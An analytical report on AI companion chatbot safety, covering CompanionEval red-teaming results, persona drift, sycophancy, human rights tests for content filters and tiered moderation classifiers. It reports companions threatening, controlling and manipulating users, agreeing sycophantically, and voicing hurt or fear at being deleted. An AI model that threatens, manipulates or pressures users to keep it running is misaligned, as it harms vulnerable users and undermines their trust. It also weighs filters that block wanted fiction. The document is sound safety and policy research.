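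Antagonists, the characters who challenge or oppose the user, did better than one might expect. Average mood rose in all four groups, although some of the increases were not significant. The paper recommends closer monitoring of people who prefer antagonists, but inconsistently also lists antagonists among the roles that generally help. Its figures give little reason to think that antagonists are harmful in themselves.

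The findings about violent content also favour people who enjoy dark stories. OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for categories such as violence and harassment, flagged 24.1% of the healthy group's exchanges and 6% to 12% of the other groups' exchanges. Violence was the most common category. In one example, a participant cheerfully described cutting an enemy to pieces, the character urged them on, and the participant's mood improved. Mood sometimes fell after a character refused a sexual request. Deng and colleagues conclude that mood had more to do with whether people got the kind of reply they wanted than with whether the content was risky.

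A flag is a poor sign of distress. One exchange flagged as harassment was a chat that described rich people as "fat cats". But a mood rating taken after five minutes would miss later distress, such as a nightmare that night.

The paper also reports that depression scores in the mildly distressed group rose again after the chats stopped, which would fit the idea that these users had come to rely on the chats. But the group had only 10 members, and the published test statistic (*Z* = 1.05) corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.29, not the reported 0.040. A result with that *p*-value could easily be chance.

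Deng and colleagues suggest that risky content tends to appear after some relationship has built up, because the first flag came on average between 13% and 46% of the way through a day's conversation. But this pattern could arise without any build-up, since the first of two flags placed at random would fall, on average, one third of the way through. Over the week, the share of violent exchanges fell from 11.6% to 8.8%, so there is no sign here that characters grew more violent as people got to know them.

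### Do companions get worse as a chat goes on?

The most direct test of conversation length is CompanionEval, which researchers released in October 2026 as part of *CompanionSafe*. They split the 13 harmful behaviours in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy into 135 specific tests. One test of control, for example, checks whether the companion gives the user orders and demands obedience. For each behaviour, the researchers created 100 imaginary users, each with a matching companion and a reason to talk to it, which made 1,300 settings.

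Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played a user trying to draw out the harmful behaviour. The model under test played the companion and was given only its character card and the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 then classified the whole chat by whether the behaviour had occurred. The researchers tested ten models four times in every setting, in chats of one, three, five and seven turns, where a turn is one message from each side.

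| Model playing the companion | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 6.9% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0% | 20.1% | 27.4% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
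| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 49.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2% | 39.7% | 48.6% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Average | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

The average unsafe rate almost tripled from one-turn to seven-turn chats. Of the seven-turn chats that became unsafe, 83.58% did so after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have passed most of them. The choice of model mattered even more than the length of the chat. GPT-5.6 Luna was safer after seven turns than five of the other models were after one.

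Longer chats are riskier in total because they contain more replies, and a single bad reply makes the whole chat unsafe. These figures do not show that companions become more dangerous as a chat goes on. Among chats that were still safe, the rate of bad replies, estimated from the published percentages, was about 6% at the second and third replies, 5% at the fourth and fifth, and 3% at the sixth and seventh. The rate probably fell because the weakest models and the hardest settings failed early. The total risk still matters to someone who talks to a companion for three hours a night.

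The simulated user also affects the results. In seven-turn chats, the opening reply was unsafe about 4.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in one-turn chats, although the companion is in the same position in both. The simulated user may have started more gently when it had more turns. The researchers tried four models in the user's role on a smaller set of settings, where the unsafe rate ranged from 5.13% to 18.65%, and chose the one with the highest rate. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but real users who aren't trying to provoke their companion should see far fewer unsafe replies.

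Claude's verdicts on 390 chats agreed closely with human labels, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Seven turns is also very short. The people who donated chats to Nguyen and colleagues had a median of 47 turns each and an average of 439, and some had chatted for months. CompanionEval starts every chat from scratch, so it cannot show what happens once a companion has a year of stored memories.

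GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest unsafe rate overall, averaging 3.80% across the four lengths, but its rate for simulated infidelity, as when a companion says that it loves someone else, was 27%. Among the five safest models, the unsafe rate averaged 9.54% for the four relational behaviours (disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity) and 6.37% for the other nine. The researchers conclude that a model can be safe in general and still behave unsafely in a relationship with a user.

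However, infidelity accounts for almost all of that gap. Without it, the other relational behaviours average about 6.5%, much the same as the rest. The safest models seem to have a blind spot for infidelity specifically, possibly because a remark about a lovely dinner with somebody else looks innocent unless the model considers who is reading it. Whether the remark does harm also depends on the user, since some people will have asked for a story about a cheating partner.

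### Why a companion drifts

Drift is a gradual change in a model's behavior during a conversation. A companion can drift into its role and lose the caution its maker trained into it, or it can drift away from the personality described on its character card. Either could explain why a gentle companion turns cruel.

Laboratory experiments show that models can slip into a role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded the internal activity of three openly available models while they played hundreds of characters. It found a direction in this activity that runs from the models' default personality, a helpful assistant, to characters such as hermits and ghosts. The researchers could also push a model along this direction. When they told Qwen 3 to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model from Alibaba. When they pushed it away from the assistant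 end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns without trying to push the models away from the assistant persona. The models stayed close to it in chats about coding and writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Messages in which the user revealed emotional vulnerability were among the triggers. This is a problem for companion apps because many people use them to talk about such things.

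In another experiment, models that had moved further from the assistant were more likely to answer harmful requests, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant. The harmful answers were things like advice on a ransomware attack rather than cruelty to the user, so this is only indirect evidence about companions. A companion also has a character card telling it to be somebody else, so it probably starts the chat some way from the assistant.

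Models can also have the opposite problem and lose the character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, an older model, drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. Newer models may hold a character for longer.

There is good evidence that companions agree too readily, which is another likely cause of drift. Juneja and Lomidze found that about nine in ten of Replika's replies supported or mirrored the user, and two of Eom and colleagues' interviewees called their companions "yes men" that offered criticism only on request. Another interviewee pointed out that a companion's only information about the user's life comes from the user, so it has no basis for correcting a distorted account.

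This agreement may make chats darker, but that is less certain. Suppose a user makes a grim joke and the companion answers with a slightly grimmer one. The user plays along, and twenty messages later the chat has reached a scene the user would never have asked for at the start. Deng and colleagues' characters did respond to violence this way, rarely refusing it and often building on it. But agreement can't explain a threat that appears suddenly in an ordinary conversation, such as one about lunch.

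Models may also imitate their own earlier replies. Once a cruel reply is in the text the model receives, another becomes a more natural continuation. This would explain why one of Eom and colleagues' interviewees found that an app refused less often after it had given in once. If this explanation is right, replacing a bad reply with the retry button should work better than arguing with the companion, because arguing leaves the bad reply in the text.

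*The Assistant Axis* reports that how far a model was from its assistant persona depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on where the model had been one reply earlier. This suggests that the effect may be limited, and that a firm change of subject might bring a companion back towards that persona. Changing the subject is hard in practice, though, because people usually respond to what they have just read.

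The effect of training on users' chats, or training to keep users talking, is the most speculative of these causes. Several companies do train on chats, and Eom and colleagues argue that private disclosures improve the very systems that then draw out more of them. Knox and colleagues include both training data and engagement among the possible causes in their taxonomy of harmful companion traits. Where Zhang and colleagues classify what a companion does, and Nguyen and colleagues how a user relies on it, this taxonomy starts from features of the companion itself. It covers 18 traits, four of them in detail:

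- The relationship has no natural end.
- The company may shut the product down.
- The companion shows high attachment anxiety, the insecurity of a partner who fears being left.
- The companion makes users feel that they must protect it.

Knox and colleagues identify possible causes and possible harms of each trait. For example, users have reported feeling guilty about deleting a Replika account, and some companions have said the idea hurt or frightened them. A company that rewards a model for long conversations could unintentionally produce this behaviour if users stay longer when the companion seems upset. At least one chatbot, XiaoIce, was explicitly optimised for engagement. But the researchers chose traits they found plausibly harmful, drawing partly on science fiction, and they present the causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

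Training for engagement would explain a clingy companion better than a violent one, since a frightened user may close the app. It could still make violence more common if dramatic scenes keep people reading. A provider could test this by training two versions of the same model, one to prolong conversations and one not, and comparing how often each writes something cruel that nobody asked for.

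## Which human rights are at stake when a character produces harmful content?

Human rights law protects both health and expression. A character's cruel message can damage someone's mental health, and a filter meant to stop such messages can also prevent people from writing the stories they want. No treaty gives people a right never to be upset by a chatbot, but human rights law can help to settle how far a provider should go to protect users and what it owes those it fails to protect.

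### The rights involved

B-Tech, a project in which the UN human rights office works with technology companies, has published a taxonomy that sorts the risks of generative AI, including chatbots and image generators, by the human right each one affects. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the taxonomy is meant to get companies and governments to consider AI in terms of human rights, which already provide agreed norms and a shared language. Iverna McGowan, who advises the UN office on technology, points out in UNRIC's *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world* that many of the risks are older than generative AI, but the technology can change them, increase them or create new ones.

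Five of the taxonomy's headings matter most for companion and character apps. The treaty articles in the table come from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) and the Convention on the Rights of the Child (CRC).

| Heading | Main treaty articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from physical and psychological harm | ICCPR 6 and 9, ICESCR 12 | A companion describes torture that the user never asked for, and the user has nightmares |
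| Rights of the child | CRC 13, 17 and 19 | A character draws a 13-year-old into a scene of sexual violence |
| Privacy | ICCPR 17, CRC 16 | A character uses a secret to threaten the user, or a moderator reads the secret |
| Freedom of thought | ICCPR 18 | A companion exploits a lonely user's trust to change what they believe |
| Freedom of expression | ICCPR 19 | A filter removes the murder from a user's detective story |

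The taxonomy wrongly attributes the right to health to Article 16 of the ICCPR, which guarantees everyone recognition as a person before the law. The right to health is in Article 12 of the ICESCR, which expressly includes mental health. The distinction matters because states must guarantee ICCPR rights immediately but may achieve most ICESCR rights gradually, as their resources allow. The United States, where Character.AI and Replika's maker have their headquarters, has ratified the ICCPR but neither the ICESCR nor the CRC.

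Article 9 of the ICCPR is another possible basis, since it protects the security of the person. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, takes this to include freedom from deliberate injury to the mind. But this protection is a poor fit when a model generates something cruel by accident, so the right to health is usually the better starting point.

Freedom of thought may be the most relevant right for relational harm. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) describes it as including the right to keep one's thoughts private and free from manipulation. The right is also absolute, so a state may not restrict it even in an emergency. Amnesty draws on a 2021 report by Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, which treats the exploitation of unequal power as a factor in whether manipulation violates the right. Power is very unequal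 in companion apps, because the provider may hold years of a user's confidences while the user knows almost nothing about how the model works.

The threshold for violating an absolute right must be high, or every advertisement and political speech would violate it. A companion that once claims to be jealous is unlikely to reach that threshold. A company that knowingly trained its companions to turn lonely subscribers against their friends would come much closer. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, similarly warns in its *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) about continuing relationships, even romantic ones, with chatbots designed to persuade.

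A safeguard can protect users from harmful content but interfere with their privacy or freedom of expression. People tell companions things they would tell nobody else, and a character that uses a confession against them abuses that trust. But to prevent this, a provider may have to scan or read the confession, and an age check may require an identity document. Moderation can also restrict legitimate expression, which is why the taxonomy lists overbroad moderation as a risk.

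### What children's rights add

The Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children freedoms as well as protection. Under Article 13, they may seek, receive and share ideas in speech, writing, art or any other form they choose. Under Article 17, states should ensure that children can get material from diverse sources, and should encourage guidelines that protect them from material harmful to their well-being. Article 19 requires states to protect children from physical and mental violence, abuse and exploitation.

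Article 17 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child is a firmer basis than Article 19 for rules about what a character may say, because it deals directly with harmful material. Article 19 is harder to apply to companion apps because it covers children in the care of a parent, guardian or other carer. A companion that comforts a child every evening may feel like a carer, but the people who drafted the treaty in the 1980s were thinking of human beings.

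In General Comment 25 (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child explained how the Convention applies online. It asked states to protect children from harmful content, including violent and sexual material. It also said that filters should block harmful material without cutting children off from information, and that any controls should respect children's privacy and take account of their growing maturity. General comments carry weight because they come from the body that monitors the treaty, but they do not bind states as the treaty does.

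The Committee leaves much less room for freedom of expression in sexual material about children. Amnesty notes that the Committee's 2019 guidelines encouraged states to extend their laws on child sexual abuse material to depictions of children who do not exist. Where a state has followed this advice for text, a provider cannot defend a sexual scene by arguing that the child is fictional.

The Council of Europe recommends quick detection of problems, crisis procedures and age-appropriate controls for children and other vulnerable people, provided that these measures do not become censorship. It does not specify when controls on a teenager's horror story would become censorship.

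### Who owes what

States have a legal duty to protect people's rights, including from harm by companies. They do this mainly through laws, regulators and courts. Amnesty cites the Committee on the Rights of the Child's view that a state is responsible for a company's infringement of children's rights if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. A government that knew companion apps were harming children and did nothing could therefore be responsible.

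Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. This responsibility applies whether or not the local government meets its own human rights obligations, so a company that breaks no law may still fail to meet it. People who suffer harm also need a remedy, which may come from a court, a regulator or the company itself.

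How much a company must do depends on its connection with the harm. The Guiding Principles distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, a guide from a non-profit that advises companies, combines this distinction with leverage, a company's power to change the situation.

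Suppose the sea captain threatens users who only wanted to talk about boats. If the provider made him vicious by fine-tuning the model on old chats, the provider probably caused the harm. It should stop the threats and help put things right. If another user wrote on the character card that the captain loves to terrify people, and the provider recommended him to newcomers without warning them, the provider contributed to the harm. The company that built the underlying model may only be directly linked to the harm, particularly if it tested the model well and its terms forbid such use. It should still use its leverage, for instance by telling the provider to fix the problem or lose access.

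Companies can dispute which of these categories applies to them, and each has an incentive to describe its own connection as the weakest. Leverage is harder to dispute, because the provider can change every conversation on the app, while a card's author can change only one character.

In a recent report to the Human Rights Council's 62nd session, which CADE summarises in *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, the UN human rights office says that companies throughout the AI supply chain should face effective regulation and due diligence requirements. The report concentrates on uses such as policing, welfare and the military, so it offers little specific advice on AI companions.

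### What due diligence would involve

Human rights due diligence is a continuing effort to find out how a product affects people's rights and to address those effects. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* divides it into four stages: assessing harms, acting on the findings, tracking the results and communicating them.

A companion provider would start by listing the ways its characters could hurt people, and then rank them by severity. The Guiding Principles measure severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. If 50,000 users a month received an unwanted mild insult and 20 received encouragement to harm themselves, the provider should deal with the encouragement first, because some of those 20 could die. A provider that ranked problems by the number of complaints might put the insults first.

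The provider should also talk to the people affected. For a companion app, these include users who have had a frightening experience, users who enjoy dark stories, teenagers, and people who have lost a companion to an update. If the provider consulted only worried parents, or only its most devoted subscribers, it would probably reach the wrong answer.

A provider could act on the findings by changing the model, cleaning the training chats, rewriting a character card or adding a filter. The Council of Europe recommends assessing such measures before introducing them, in case they restrict expression more than intended. The provider could run a new filter for a week without letting it block anything, and have reviewers check a sample of what it would have blocked. If half the sample were crime fiction that users wanted, the provider would find out before the filter affected anyone.

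Tracking requires at least two figures, the number of unsolicited violent replies that still reach users and the number of wanted replies that the filter blocks. A provider that tracks only the first can always improve its score by blocking more. The provider should publish both figures in the last stage, when it communicates the results.

The Guiding Principles apply to companies of every size, though a small company may use simpler methods. Two people running a character app can't afford a research department, but they can read a sample of consenting users' chats and answer complaints. If they can't do that, they should not offer the app to children.

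Many users would first notice the difference when they complain. Some long-term users interviewed by Eom and colleagues said companies had blamed them for what their companions wrote. A better procedure would start by checking everything the model received. The provider could then explain what had probably gone wrong, delete a memory that kept causing problems and, if the user still wanted to leave, refund the subscription. The Council of Europe would also give people a meaningful explanation of how the system works and let them download their conversations and anything they created with the AI. Users whose stories a filter has wrongly blocked also need a way to complain.

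### Testing a filter

Freedom of expression is not absolute. Article 19(3) of the ICCPR allows a restriction that meets three conditions:

- **Legality:** a clear and accessible law provides for the restriction.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** no milder measure would achieve the aim, and the benefit outweighs the damage to expression.

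The test applies directly to a state that orders providers to install a filter. A provider that installs one voluntarily can apply the same test to its own published rules. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the American think tank The Future of Free Speech, used Article 19 to judge the rules of eight general-purpose models. They found that restrictions on hate speech and disinformation were mostly vague and had no clear connection to a legitimate aim. They did not examine companion apps or rules on violent fiction.

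In their view, strict controls are often appropriate for specialised chatbots, such as those for customer service, because people use them for a narrow task. This exception does not fit companion apps well. Although these apps may look specialised, people use them for many purposes, from talking about bereavement to role-playing space battles.

Suppose a provider is choosing between two filters for adults. One blocks all violent role-play, while the other blocks only unsolicited graphic violence.

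The broad filter does better on legality because "no violent role-play" is easy to state. The provider would still have to explain whether the rule covers a boxing match, or a scene in which someone rehearses standing up to an abusive father. The narrow filter is harder to predict. Whether a scene is "unsolicited" depends on what came before, and a user may not know that an old memory made the scene look invited. The provider could reduce this problem by publishing examples and telling users when the filter has changed a reply.

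Providers could defend both filters as protecting health. This argument is convincing for unsolicited graphic violence, since some users have had lasting nightmares, but much weaker for adults who want a violent story. Deng and colleagues found that people's moods depended more on whether they got the kind of reply they wanted than on whether its content was risky. Providers may also want to avoid bad publicity, an understandable business aim that isn't on the treaty's list.

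The broad filter may fail the necessity test if the narrow filter, which is a milder measure, protects users nearly as well. If the narrow filter misses many unsolicited scenes, the provider has to compare the benefits and drawbacks of each filter.

Suppose an app produces 1,000 replies containing graphic violence, 900 that users wanted and 100 that they did not. Suppose also that the broad filter blocks 95% of all violent replies, while the narrow one blocks 70% of the unwanted replies but wrongly blocks 5% of the wanted ones.

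| | Unwanted replies blocked | Wanted replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Broad filter | 95 | 855 |
| Narrow filter | 70 | 45 |

The broad filter blocks 25 more unwanted replies but also 810 more wanted ones, or about 32 for each unwanted reply. That would be hard to justify unless the unwanted replies were extremely dangerous. These figures also leave out the non-graphic content that the broad filter blocks, such as sword fights. On Character.AI, a ban on violent role-play could affect about 320 of the 1,468 popular characters that Kieserman and colleagues examined.

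The answer could be different on a companion app for bereaved people, where users might have wanted only 100 of the 1,000 violent replies. With the same error rates, the broad filter would stop 225 more unwanted replies than the narrow one, but it would also block 90 more wanted ones. A provider could reasonably choose the broad filter there, especially if it told people about it before they signed up.

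A broad filter also restricts adults more when the law requires it than when a single provider chooses it. An adult who dislikes one app's filter can try one of several hundred others, but not if every app must use the same filter. Switching is harder for someone who already has a companion, because, as the Council of Europe notes, users cannot currently move their interaction history easily from one AI product to another. A provider that introduces a broad filter for existing users therefore restricts them more than one that has had the same filter from the start.

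### The same filters for 14-year-olds

Protecting health is a stronger reason to restrict content when the user is 14, and the user's request for violence counts for less. Teenagers often ask for things to see what happens, and may not know how a detailed torture scene will affect them until they have read it. The narrow filter would allow that scene as long as they asked for it, so it protects them too little.

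The broad filter would block too much. It would stop a 14-year-old from inventing a battle with a dragon, acting out *Macbeth* or practising what to say to a bully. General Comment 25 calls for controls that respond to a child's maturity, and most 14-year-olds already read and watch stories with some violence in them. They also have a right to create such stories under Article 13.

A better filter for this age would block graphic violence, whether or not the user asked for it, and threats against the user that are not part of the story. It would allow milder fictional violence. Because this filter is less restrictive than the broad one, the broad one fails the necessity test unless the provider can show that the milder one does not work. If a provider's classifier can't distinguish a dragon fight from a torture scene, the provider might use the broad filter for teenagers, but only until it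 builds a better one.

European case law gives states considerable room to protect young readers. The European Court of Human Rights has often repeated that freedom of expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". The phrase comes from a 1976 case, *Handyside v. the United Kingdom*, about a reference book for schoolchildren that included a section on sex. But the Court ruled against the publisher, accepting that Britain could seize the book to protect the morals of the young.

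That does not settle what a 14-year-old may read today. Morals have changed since 1976, and a chatbot, unlike a book, responds to the reader and remembers their name. There is also no good evidence on how violent role-play affects children of this age, so the provider has to act on a cautious guess and should revise the filter if evidence shows it is too strict or too lax.

### Do human rights apply to a company's chatbot?

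One objection to this approach is that treaties bind states. No human rights court will hear a complaint against Replika under the ICCPR, and a private company may decide what kind of fiction it sells. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), an earlier study of chatbot rules, accepts the legal point but uses the treaty standards because they are global and relatively robust, and because experts had already applied them to digital companies.

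This is a good reason to use human rights as a standard, but it doesn't give users anything they can enforce. The Guiding Principles describe how companies are expected to behave, and a company that ignores them may face only criticism. A user who wants compensation will normally need a national law, such as one on consumer protection or negligence. Even a good law may not help much if the company has run out of money.

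Upsetting speech does not in itself violate anyone's rights, and a provider that treated every complaint as a violation would have to remove any character that upset someone. The Guiding Principles use a different test, which is whether a company has an adverse impact on human rights. According to the UN office's guide to the Principles, a company has such an impact when it removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy a right. A rude character that irritates a user won't normally do this, but an unprompted scene of sexual violence that leads to weeks of broken sleep might. If the provider knew that its companions had this effect and carried on, it would have failed in its responsibility, whether or not a court would call the scene a violation.

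The most difficult objection is that freedom of expression belongs to people, and a language model has no opinions that a filter could suppress. Some people conclude that governments may restrict its output as freely as they regulate household appliances.

A person who writes a character card is expressing something, and so is the user who writes half of the story. Readers also have a right to receive ideas, which doesn't obviously disappear because software produced the sentence. A government that banned chatbots from criticising it would be interfering with its citizens' freedom of expression, even if chatbots have no such right themselves. US law is unsettled on whether AI output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge was not yet prepared to treat Character.AI's output as speech, while *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) argues that current doctrine protects AI-generated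 content despite its harms.

The European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on generative AI. The Council of Europe suggests criteria for deciding how much protection AI-assisted expression deserves, including how far a person directed the output, what design choices shaped it, and whether it reflects, transforms or departs from what the user intended. A user who asks a sea captain character for a ghost story, then corrects the plot and chooses the ending, has a strong claim to protection for that story. If the captain suddenly threatens to come to the user's house, the user's right to free expression gives that message very little protection.

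The criteria therefore support a filter that targets unsolicited content, because a reply that departs from what the user wanted is more likely to upset them and less likely to count as their expression. But the criteria shouldn't be decisive. Readers enjoy surprises, and a character's death that the user hadn't planned may improve the story. The right to receive ideas also includes ideas that nobody requested.

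### How much should governments forbid?

Amnesty wants governments to go much further than filters and ban standalone generative AI systems that depend on unlawful web scraping, the mass copying of online material to train models. Its definition of a standalone system includes chatbots, so the ban could cover a companion app whose model was trained on unlawfully scraped data.

Amnesty's main argument concerns how companies obtained people's data, not what characters say. The ban would remove kind companions along with cruel ones, but would still allow a cruel companion trained on lawfully obtained data. It would also take away relationships that some users depend on. Critics could use Amnesty's own test against it, since courts might protect privacy through less drastic measures such as fines, licences or orders to delete data. Amnesty would probably reply that these come too late once a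 company has built its product on a mass invasion of privacy. It also argues that companies can build generative AI without unlawful scraping, for example by training smaller models on more limited data. Resolving this dispute would not help a provider decide which violent scenes to block.

The UN human rights office is more cautious than Amnesty. According to CADE's summary, the office wants states to avoid or prohibit certain AI systems where they cannot effectively reduce serious risks. This would make a ban on companion apps a last resort, after the government had considered whether safer models and better filters could solve the problem.

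Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues worry more about models that refuse lawful requests. They accept that safeguards are necessary, but their ranking gives models points for engaging with controversial subjects. Grok 4 came first, with 65.2% of the available points and a perfect score for answering contentious political and social prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 came third, with 58.6% overall and 11.7 out of 16 for answering those prompts. In the simulated crises in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, a later Grok model performed worst among the general assistants and a later Claude model performed best.

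The tests measure different abilities in different versions of the models, so they don't show that greater openness makes a chatbot less safe. A chatbot can argue both sides of a debate about colonial history without encouraging someone who wants to hurt themselves. A companion could discuss any political question its user raises and play a murderer in a story they chose together, yet never threaten the user when they come home from work.

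## How do tiered classifiers decide what a character may say?

To catch such a threat before the user reads it, providers mostly rely on classifiers. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a message is to belong to a category, such as graphic violence. The provider sets a threshold, and a message that scores above it triggers an action. Some providers divide their checks into tiers because a single threshold for all content and users, though simpler, would treat a torture scene the same way for a 14-year-old as for an adult.

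### From the user's message to the screen

Suppose a user tells the sea captain about a bad day at work. A complete pipeline has four stages:

1. A classifier checks the user's message.
2. The language model writes the captain's reply.
3. A classifier checks the reply, ideally along with the conversation that led to it.
4. The app shows the reply or takes some other action.

Checking the user's message can stop a forbidden request before it reaches the model. Character.AI then displays the notice "Your message may not meet our community guidelines and wasn't sent", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' policies. But a character may threaten a user who has only complained about work, and only a check on the reply can stop that. In mid-2025 Character.AI ran classifiers on its models' replies, according to its answers to eSafety, while Chub AI checked no replies and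 instead chose models that it believed were less likely to write adult content. eSafety asked about sexual and self-harm material, so these answers don't show whether either company checked for violence.

If the reply passes, the app shows it. If it fails, the app can regenerate, which means discarding the reply and having the model write another. This works well when the bad reply was a fluke. Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. In a chat where 1% of the model's possible replies are harmful, regenerating leaves about one harmful reply in every 1,000 that the user sees. If the chat has drifted so far that half of the possible replies are harmful, almost one in ten of the replies the user sees will still be harmful.

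Users can also regenerate a reply by pressing retry. With the same filter, someone who asks five times for a forbidden scene has about a 41% chance of getting it, if each attempt is independent. That fits the account of the interviewee who pressed retry four or five times until the app produced what they had asked for.

The app can also redirect the conversation. When Chai's classifiers flagged a user's message as inappropriate, a different model, trained for this purpose, replied that the message was not acceptable. Other apps just block the content. Character.AI told eSafety that when it filtered a reply, a pop-up warned the user to follow its terms and guidelines. This warning makes sense if the user was trying to get the forbidden content, but if the character became nasty without prompting, the app is blaming the user for something the model wrote.

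Finally, the provider can escalate a case to a person. ConductAtlas notes that Character.AI's human reviewers can access both users' messages and the AI's, and OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a similar combination of real-time classifiers and human review. But people can read only a tiny share of the messages. In September 2025, Character.AI had 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors, for over 20 million users. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff. Providers can therefore realistically escalate only rare and serious cases.

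### Three meanings of "tiered"

Tiers can refer to how severe the content is, how old the user is, or the order in which the checks run, and a system can combine all three. The following invented scheme uses severity and age.

| Captain's reply | Adult | Aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| A sword fight in an adventure story | Allow | Allow |
| Graphic torture that the user asked for | Allow | Regenerate in a milder form |
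| Graphic torture that the user did not ask for | Regenerate | Regenerate in a milder form |
| A threat to the user outside the story | Regenerate | Regenerate and escalate |
| Sexual content about a child | Block and escalate | Block and escalate |

The sword fight and the torture scene differ in severity, which a classifier can judge fairly well from the words. To tell whether the user asked for the torture, a classifier needs the earlier conversation, so one that reads only the latest reply cannot apply this table.

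Character.AI is the best-known example of tiers by age. In late 2024 it built a separate model for teenagers. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) describes this as an attempt to guide the model away from sensitive or suggestive replies. According to the company's guidelines, archived by ConductAtlas, the under-18 model has "additional and more conservative classifiers" and teenagers can use fewer characters than adults. Character.AI told eSafety that it had adjusted these classifiers to filter out a larger share of content on harmful topics. Its published answers do not include the thresholds or the number of harmless replies that the stricter settings blocked.

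These tiers are now mostly gone. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company decided to end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Common Sense Media's testers had earlier reached sexual role-play with the teenage restrictions switched on, so the tier did not work reliably. Age tiers are still used elsewhere. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17. *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (Slashdot, 2026) mentions stronger protections concerning suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, but not violence.

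Checks can also run in sequence, as a cascade. A small, fast classifier checks every message, and a slower one rechecks only those the first one flagged. Ren and colleagues screened their Replika snippets this way. Some vendors of moderation tools sell cascades. One of them, Alice, describes an optional extra check that re-evaluates flagged messages in context and clears those that the customer's policy permits.

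The fast classifier can still be accurate. *CoPE* (2025) presents a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify content, that applies any written policy it is given. It matched or beat the accuracy of leading general models across seven areas of harm at about 1% of their size, and one version can run on a single consumer graphics card. A provider could give such a model a different policy for each age group instead of training separate classifiers.

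### Why most flags can be wrong

Two numbers show how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are in fact harmful. Researchers often combine them in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A classifier with 100% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of about 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 55%.

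Suppose an app produces 1,000,000 replies, and 10,000 of them (1%) are harmful. A standard check catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A strict check uses a lower threshold, so it catches 98% of the harmful replies but wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones. The provider can add a slower second check that keeps 95% of the correct flags and only 10% of the wrong ones.

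| Checks used | Harmful replies caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% | 90.0% | 26.3% |
| Strict | 9,800 | 148,500 | 6.2% | 98.0% | 11.6% |
| Standard, then second check | 8,550 | 4,950 | 63.3% | 85.5% | 72.8% |
| Strict, then second check | 9,310 | 14,850 | 38.5% | 93.1% | 54.5% |

Because harmful replies are so rare, more than five in six of the standard check's flags are false alarms. The strict check prevents another 800 harmful replies but also raises 99,000 more false alarms.

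Adding the second, slower check removes nine tenths of the false alarms. If it costs 20 times as much per reply as the fast check, using it only on replies the fast check flags roughly doubles the cost of moderation, while running it on every reply would multiply the cost by 20.

A cascade also makes a strict first check more practical. In the example, the strict check followed by the second one catches more harmful replies than the standard check alone, with less than a third of the false alarms. The second check cannot catch a harmful reply that the first one missed, so the first needs high recall. The example assumes that the second check is equally good at every kind of flag, but the two checks may misclassify the same scenes, particularly if they come from similar models.

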